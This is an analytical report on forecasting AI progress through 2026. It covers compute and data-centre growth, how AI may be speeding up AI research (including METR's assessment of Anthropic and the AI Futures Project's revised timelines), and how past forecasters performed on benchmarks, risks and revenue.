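Estimates more precise than a range are hard to make, partly because companies differ. Grok 3 had about ten times the compute of its best rivals but was only somewhat better than them, which Epoch AI attributed to xAI's methods being less efficient. Grok 3 was far better than Grok 2, which had 10 to 15 times less compute. So an outsider who compares models across companies can easily mistake a difference in methods for evidence that more compute doesn't help much.

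The gain also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training techniques behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. That would be worth 17 months of progress even at the five-month rate. But the estimate relies on limited data and varies by benchmark. For models of the same size, Zhang and colleagues likewise found much larger gains in mathematics than on a test of knowledge.

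Adding up the efficiency gains from individual inventions tends to exaggerate the total. FlashAttention, for example, triples the speed of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. If attention takes a fifth of the training time (an illustrative figure), the whole run is only 1.15 times faster. Other inventions have no obvious multiplier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long prompts, which needed so much memory under the original design that the chips would have sat almost idle. A 2019 design made long prompts practical but performed worse at any given length, and later designs recovered most of the loss. No realistic amount of extra compute would have given the original design the same ability.

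### Chips, power and sites in late 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

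The leading developers are growing faster than the market. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is rising threefold.

Epoch AI also tracks agentic inference capacity, which is how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agentic inference capacity is relevant to how many agents a developer can run and to reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate huge numbers of attempts at tasks. A forecaster who counts only operations per second may therefore underestimate growth in reinforcement learning. The measure is less useful for estimating the size of the next pretraining run.

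Data centres are easier to observe than chips because they show up in satellite images and building permits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, a study of over 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity had doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing power per watt at record sites rose by about 40% a year.

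The largest AI data center by power in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures include power for computing hardware but not for cooling, and about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 had the most computing power despite ranking second in electrical power, probably because its chips do more work per watt.

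Outsiders can use construction schedules to estimate compute a year or more ahead. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to set a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, with no larger site until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million. Two more should reach about 3.5 million by January 2028. The record would double about every ten months from July 2026 to January 2028, instead of every seven. The wait for a larger site may matter less than it appears to, since several other sites were due to reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and a developer can split its work among them.

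These schedules can slip. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. By November 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would be complete in the second quarter of 2028, and its June list of record-setting sites up to January 2028 had already omitted it. A few months' delay makes little difference to a long-range forecast, but it can delay a model until the following year.

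### Why four times the chips do not make a model four times as large

Companies use most of their chips for things other than the final training run, such as serving users, testing ideas on smaller models, generating training data and repeating runs that fail. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, even though the three companies differ greatly in size.

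Developers also need the same chips to serve users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic was so short of chips that it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

Suppose a developer quadruples its compute while its product takes off and it moves into reinforcement learning. With invented figures, in arbitrary units:

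| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 40 | 240 |
| Experiments and data generation | 45 | 120 |
| Pretraining the final model | 14 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning on the final model | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

Pretraining compute grows by a factor of only 1.4. If the developer increases weights and data in equal proportion, the model has about 1.2 times as many weights. It could still be much better, because reinforcement learning compute grows twentyfold. An outsider who assumed a pretraining run four times as large would misjudge how the developer built the model and overestimate its running cost.

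GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Once newer post-training techniques worked, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and took far less additional compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for pretraining to continue the roughly hundredfold increase between earlier GPT generations.

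### The pause after GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about ten times the compute of any earlier model. For almost two years after that, nearly every leading model used a similar amount or less. As of September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that most of the best models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

Some observers took the pause as a sign that scaling no longer produced worthwhile gains. In an early-2025 analysis, Epoch AI considered this weak evidence and gave practical reasons for a delay. When methods are improving quickly, a company benefits from waiting, because the same compute will train a better model later. A larger run also needs new engineering and a lot of hardware. The cluster for a $300 million run costs $3 billion or more, because the run's cost covers only months of use from chips that last for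 years. Even xAI, which built unusually fast, took four months to bring 100,000 H100s into service.

The analysis then predicted that progress would speed up as the larger runs arrived. At the five-month rate, a tenfold increase in compute equalled 17 months of improvement in methods, and methods had another 10 months to improve before the end of 2025. Together, these gave 27 months of progress in less than a year, more than in the whole period since GPT-4.

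Progress in 2025 was fast, but the larger runs don't seem to have been the main cause. Growth in the ECI had already sped up almost a year before Grok 3, and Epoch AI links that change to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. The trend for reasoning models didn't obviously bend when the larger runs arrived. One specific prediction, 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, was also about nine points too high. A forecast can therefore be about right on compute and still be wrong about what drives progress.

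### The arguments about a slowdown

Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

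The leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. Their growth then has to slow to the industry's rate, or the industry has to grow faster. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

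Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute ahead of revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before revenue rose to over $47 billion by May 2026. Of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips, the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. These deals are good evidence that a lack of money won't stop compute growth in 2027, but weaker evidence for 2029, because they rely on suppliers whose own finances depend on the AI boom.

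Power will probably delay individual sites rather than stop growth outright, at least until 2028. Few sites have the large grid connection that a data centre needs. Anthropic dealt with this by using five sites from different developers at once, with a combined 1.43 GW. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and several sites of 1.5 GW or more are due by 2028.

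Training runs can't keep getting longer either. If methods and chips keep improving and budgets keep growing, a company can eventually get a better model by starting later with better technology than by training for longer. Let *g* be the combined rate of improvement. A run that lasts *T* years and must finish on a fixed date uses technology that is *T* years old by the end, so its value is proportional to *T*e<sup>−*gT*</sup>, which is highest at *T* = 1/*g*. If a month of training achieves 3.8 times as much each year, *g* is 1.33 and the best length is nine months. Epoch AI estimates about the same limit and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares training compute, which grows 4.8-fold a year, with the compute a leading cluster could supply in a one-year run, which grows 3.2-fold. At those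 rates, the first would catch up with the second around March 2029, and training compute on a single cluster could then grow no faster than 3.2-fold a year.

Developers have less room to scale up reinforcement learning than they used to. A 2025 estimate suggested they could increase its compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it equals pretraining after eight months, and the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. It expected developers to return to larger training runs overall, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not published a compute figure, so outsiders cannot check that prediction. Shortages of good text or suitable training tasks could also hold developers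 back.

None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add chips every year, and each generation of chips would be better than the last. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, while methods kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold. Capability scores tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so a gain of 14 points a year on the ECI would fall to about 11. Methods might also improve more slowly, since researchers need compute for their experiments. A slowdown of this size looks more likely than not by 2029, but the sites and loans already in place make it less likely in 2027.

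### How uncertainty about compute widens a forecast

Errors in a compute estimate multiply. These are plausible 80% ranges for someone outside OpenAI estimating the effective compute of its flagship model two years ahead. The first is Epoch AI's error margin for a site's power, and the rest are judgements.

| Input | Could be too high or too low by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Chips in service | 1.4 |
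| Share of chips in the final run | 2 |
| Length of the run | 1.5 |
| Share of peak speed | 1.2 |
| Number format | 1.4 |
| Two years of better methods | 1.9 |

The last factor is half the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between five-month and eight-month doubling. If every error were in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 13. Independent errors partly cancel, so we combine them by squaring the logarithms of the factors, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is a factor of about 3 either way, or a tenfold range.

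If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the ECI rises by 14 points a year, a factor of 3 in compute corresponds to about 7 points, or six months of progress. An error of that size in either direction turns a forecast of 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 into a range from 33% to 67%. This range excludes any error in how compute translates into ability. The calculation also assumes that planned sites open and that investors keep paying. A forecaster who doubts this should add a separate slow scenario with its own probability, because widening the interval around a single central forecast would hide the reason for the doubt.

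A developer already knows most of what is in the table. If OpenAI were certain of its chips, schedule and number format, only the uncertainty about methods would remain, and the range would shrink from 7 points either way to about 4. This gives developers an advantage over outsiders, but only until their plans change. Anyone who had planned in 2024 for a GPT-5 larger than GPT-4.5 would have been wrong about its compute within a year.

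## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. A trend line fitted to past releases already reflects whatever help earlier models gave. If each new model gives more help than the last, progress will be faster than the trend.

The error starts small, which makes it hard to catch. Suppose the ECI has been rising by 14 points a year:

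| Time from now | Gain at a constant pace | Gain if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 8 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 20 points |
| 24 months | 28 points | 61 points |

The constant-pace forecast is about one point too low after six months and 33 points too low after two years. The six-month gap is no larger than the usual scatter of models around the line, so a six-month backtest would barely show it.

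### From a faster researcher to faster progress

AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. People quote very different numbers, partly because some mean how much more a researcher gets done, others how much faster methods improve, and others how much faster models' capabilities rise. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the three are related.

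Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. If researchers get four times as much done with no extra compute, methods improve twice as fast. Capabilities then speed up by less than that, because they also depend on training compute, which AI help does not increase. If methods and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and only methods speed up, the overall pace is the average of the new pace of methods and 1:

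| Researcher's output | Pace of methods | Pace of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |

So an employee who truthfully reports getting four times as much done may work at a company whose models improve only one and a half times as fast. For AI to double a company's rate of progress, its researchers must get far more than twice as much done. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, allowing for some uncertainty in the inputs.

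Even that would only start the doubling, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that a company needs about a tenfold gain to sustain a doubled pace for several months, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### Why usage figures do not measure progress

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than its people's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, with several agents often running at once. Six hours that an agent spends on a hopeless approach add as much to this total as six hours on a useful one.

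OpenAI's other figures have similar problems. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th-percentile user over $7,000, but these figures measure spending rather than results. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown a great deal, so the agents can't explain the whole increase. A fall in requests for technical help from other teams is better evidence, because it suggests that agents solved problems that used to delay people.

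Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. This limits how much research gains from faster coding. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for coding and four for choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Making the coding a hundred times faster would raise that only to about 2.5 times. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures for this reason.

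Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, under every standard economic model Kwa tried. The calculation assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

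Surveying the researchers is no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought its staff survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are bad at judging such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In informal emoji polls in October 2026, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. That is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

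The alternative is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring agents, calls this a lagging measure, because the acceleration shows up only once a model has the new abilities. The measure also doesn't separate how much of the improvement came from AI, people and compute.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR used both kinds of evidence in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly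 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

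That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores are too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

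Public scores allow a rough check. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 153 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. That rise of 21 points is 1.5 times the old rate of 14 points a year, though perhaps three of the points came from recalculating the index, which would lower the ratio to 1.3. The two scores belong to models from different companies, so they can't confirm a doubling at Anthropic, but they do suggest that progress sped up.

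METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Interviewees gave different explanations. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

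Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to test the 80% guess. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Full publication would therefore not have settled whether the guess was right.

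There were smaller problems with the process too. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither fact establishes the direction of any bias, because a claim of rapid progress could attract both investors and regulators.

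Still, METR learned things that outsiders could not. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

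### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which produced the detailed scenario of rapid AI progress *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is consistent with 80% of a doubling, which is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, if speed-ups multiply.

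The group had published forecasts from its own mathematical model less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. It gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

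After reading METR's report, all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks. METR's report was the largest single influence, though not the only one. These were their main calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
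| Extend the recent rise in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that reach 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

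The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than the model usually produces as the speed-up rises to 1.7.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. The estimates of staff speed-up and of automation come from Anthropic, and the last method depends directly on METR's 80% guess. The straight-line method is more robust because it needs only the recent pace of progress, not an explanation for it. But it would give a later date if the pace had risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of doubling.

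METR's own uncertainty is wide enough to change the conclusion. This table applies the same formula as before to other values:

| Overall acceleration | AI's part, if it explains 50% | AI's part, if it explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.74 times |
| 3 times | 1.73 times | 2.41 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Every figure in the top row is in or very close to that range. So the findings could be very surprising or hardly surprising, depending on which of the numbers that METR would not rule out are correct.

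A surprising report should also raise some doubt about its own accuracy. Suppose the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up starts at the model's 4%, and METR would announce a doubling nine times out of ten if the speed-up was that large and one time in ten if it was smaller. The announcement then raises the probability from 4% to 27%. To reach 50%, METR would have to be 24 times as likely to announce a doubling in the first case as in the second. Keeping only the model runs that reach 1.7 leaves out this calculation and assumes METR's figure is correct.

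However, the 4% is also doubtful, because it came from a model that its makers now think was wrong. Earlier evidence pointed the same way. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. The public scores alone could have reflected a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace, but the newer internal models that METR included make that explanation less likely.

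METR's report is a good reason to expect faster progress in 2027 than the old trend implies, but a weaker reason to predict that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive that year. That would also require the acceleration to continue and to extend to the parts of research that AI does worst.

### Compute, judgement and one-off gains

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also need compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to (labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (experiment compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

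If only labour increased, researchers would have to get 7.4 times as much done for methods to improve three times as fast. If experiment compute also tripled relative to the old trend, a threefold gain in labour would be enough. Labour would then explain 55% of the faster progress in methods. If all of METR's 80% divides in the same way, AI's labour accounts for 44% of the overall acceleration. Tadepalli also arrives at a share below half.

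The argument depends on whether compute for experiments grew faster than before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assumes that growth accelerated for labour but not for compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but a single snapshot can't show a change in growth. A series of snapshots would help more than another staff survey.

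The forecast depends partly on how much of the acceleration comes from moving chips into experiments and how much from AI labour. A company that raises experiments' share of its compute from 30% to 60% can't double that share again and must then wait for new chips, whereas AI labour can grow with every new model. If chips explain half the acceleration, progress may stay fast without speeding up much further.

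Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. If waiting for experiments took up half of every research project, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace at which methods improve, and a doubling of capabilities requires more than that. But compute could still become the limit at a higher speed. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but considers a runaway acceleration afterwards far from certain. Even without one, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

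Models' limited judgement could also hold back progress. OpenAI's agents do little high-level planning, and in tests in November, METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. A forecaster can't work out when a model will choose research directions better than an experienced scientist by extending a trend in automated coding. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) makes a related point about the further step from AI research to all expert work, which many people with longer timelines think requires slow-to-collect data from other fields. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this.

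Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since then, compared with threefold a year before 2024. A similar gain could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. That gain would have to be new, or have reached Anthropic late, because METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models. METR noted that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, so it may have been catching up.

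A forecaster can allow for this speed-up with separate scenarios. Over the next year, the leading model's ECI score would rise 14 points on the old trend, about 20 at 1.4 times that pace, and 28 at double the pace. A rise of about 20 points looks like the best central guess. The old trend is now the optimistic case for anyone who needs time to prepare, and the doubled pace is likely enough that a safety team should plan for it.

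### How far experts disagreed in 2025

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked forecasters about such an acceleration a year earlier. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the pilot study, which surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

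The two groups' medians moved much closer, to 20.5% and 18%, when they were told to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Good results on RE-Bench, where tasks take about a day, would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected models to master it by 2027. They disagreed more about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert group thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

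The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level generality, while superforecasters doubted that it would overcome physical limits and human intervention so quickly.

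Eighteen people are too few to represent either group, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of a thousand or more. But the study identified a result that would bring the two sides together on the pace of progress. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week on tasks that mostly have clear answers, which is still well short of a month of open-ended research.

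## How outside forecasters have done

Most forecasts about AI that automates research cannot be scored yet, but many forecasts made in 2022 or 2024 about benchmarks, mathematics contests and company revenue can be, because the outcomes are now known.

### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

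Progress in AI surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
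| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results were far from independent, because faster progress in language models raised all four. Multiplying the forecast probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, is therefore misleading. The table shows one large error that both groups shared, and it is only modest evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters.

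Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts may have known something that superforecasters didn't, or experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields.

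Individual participants did no better overall than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This comparison favours the rules because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule of no change would have done badly on AI benchmarks. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

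Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected, so the results are little help in deciding whose warnings about catastrophe to believe.

### Close on benchmarks, low on dangers

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran an open survey of forecasts for 2025 (Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress.

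Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column gives the size of each miss in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |
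| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert, so scores are not percentages. The outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast was close partly because OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, which gave people who answered late a much better starting point.

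The respondents' largest benchmark miss was on hacking. They also underestimated the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework rated its models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the weapons rating would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

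These questions concerned what OpenAI would declare as well as what its models could do. Some respondents thought the company would be reluctant to announce a higher risk, but that would have applied to every area, not just weapons. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and they seem to have been right. Epoch AI thinks the weapons forecasts were wrong mainly because respondents didn't expect the second, which happened.

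A safety team that relied on this survey would have planned well for AI progress in mathematics but badly for progress in hacking and weapons. Respondents who expected machines to match people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, so people's long-range views were a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust for the coming year.

Survey respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

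### What people expected in mathematics

In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, thirty years away, as Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI's models seem to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd adds that formal validation could take several years.

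The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the group of 339 experts that Murphy and colleagues assembled, came closer but was still far off. In August and September 2025, the panel, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, as Aigazine reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030 puts only about 4% in the first year, when the Navier–Stokes result came.

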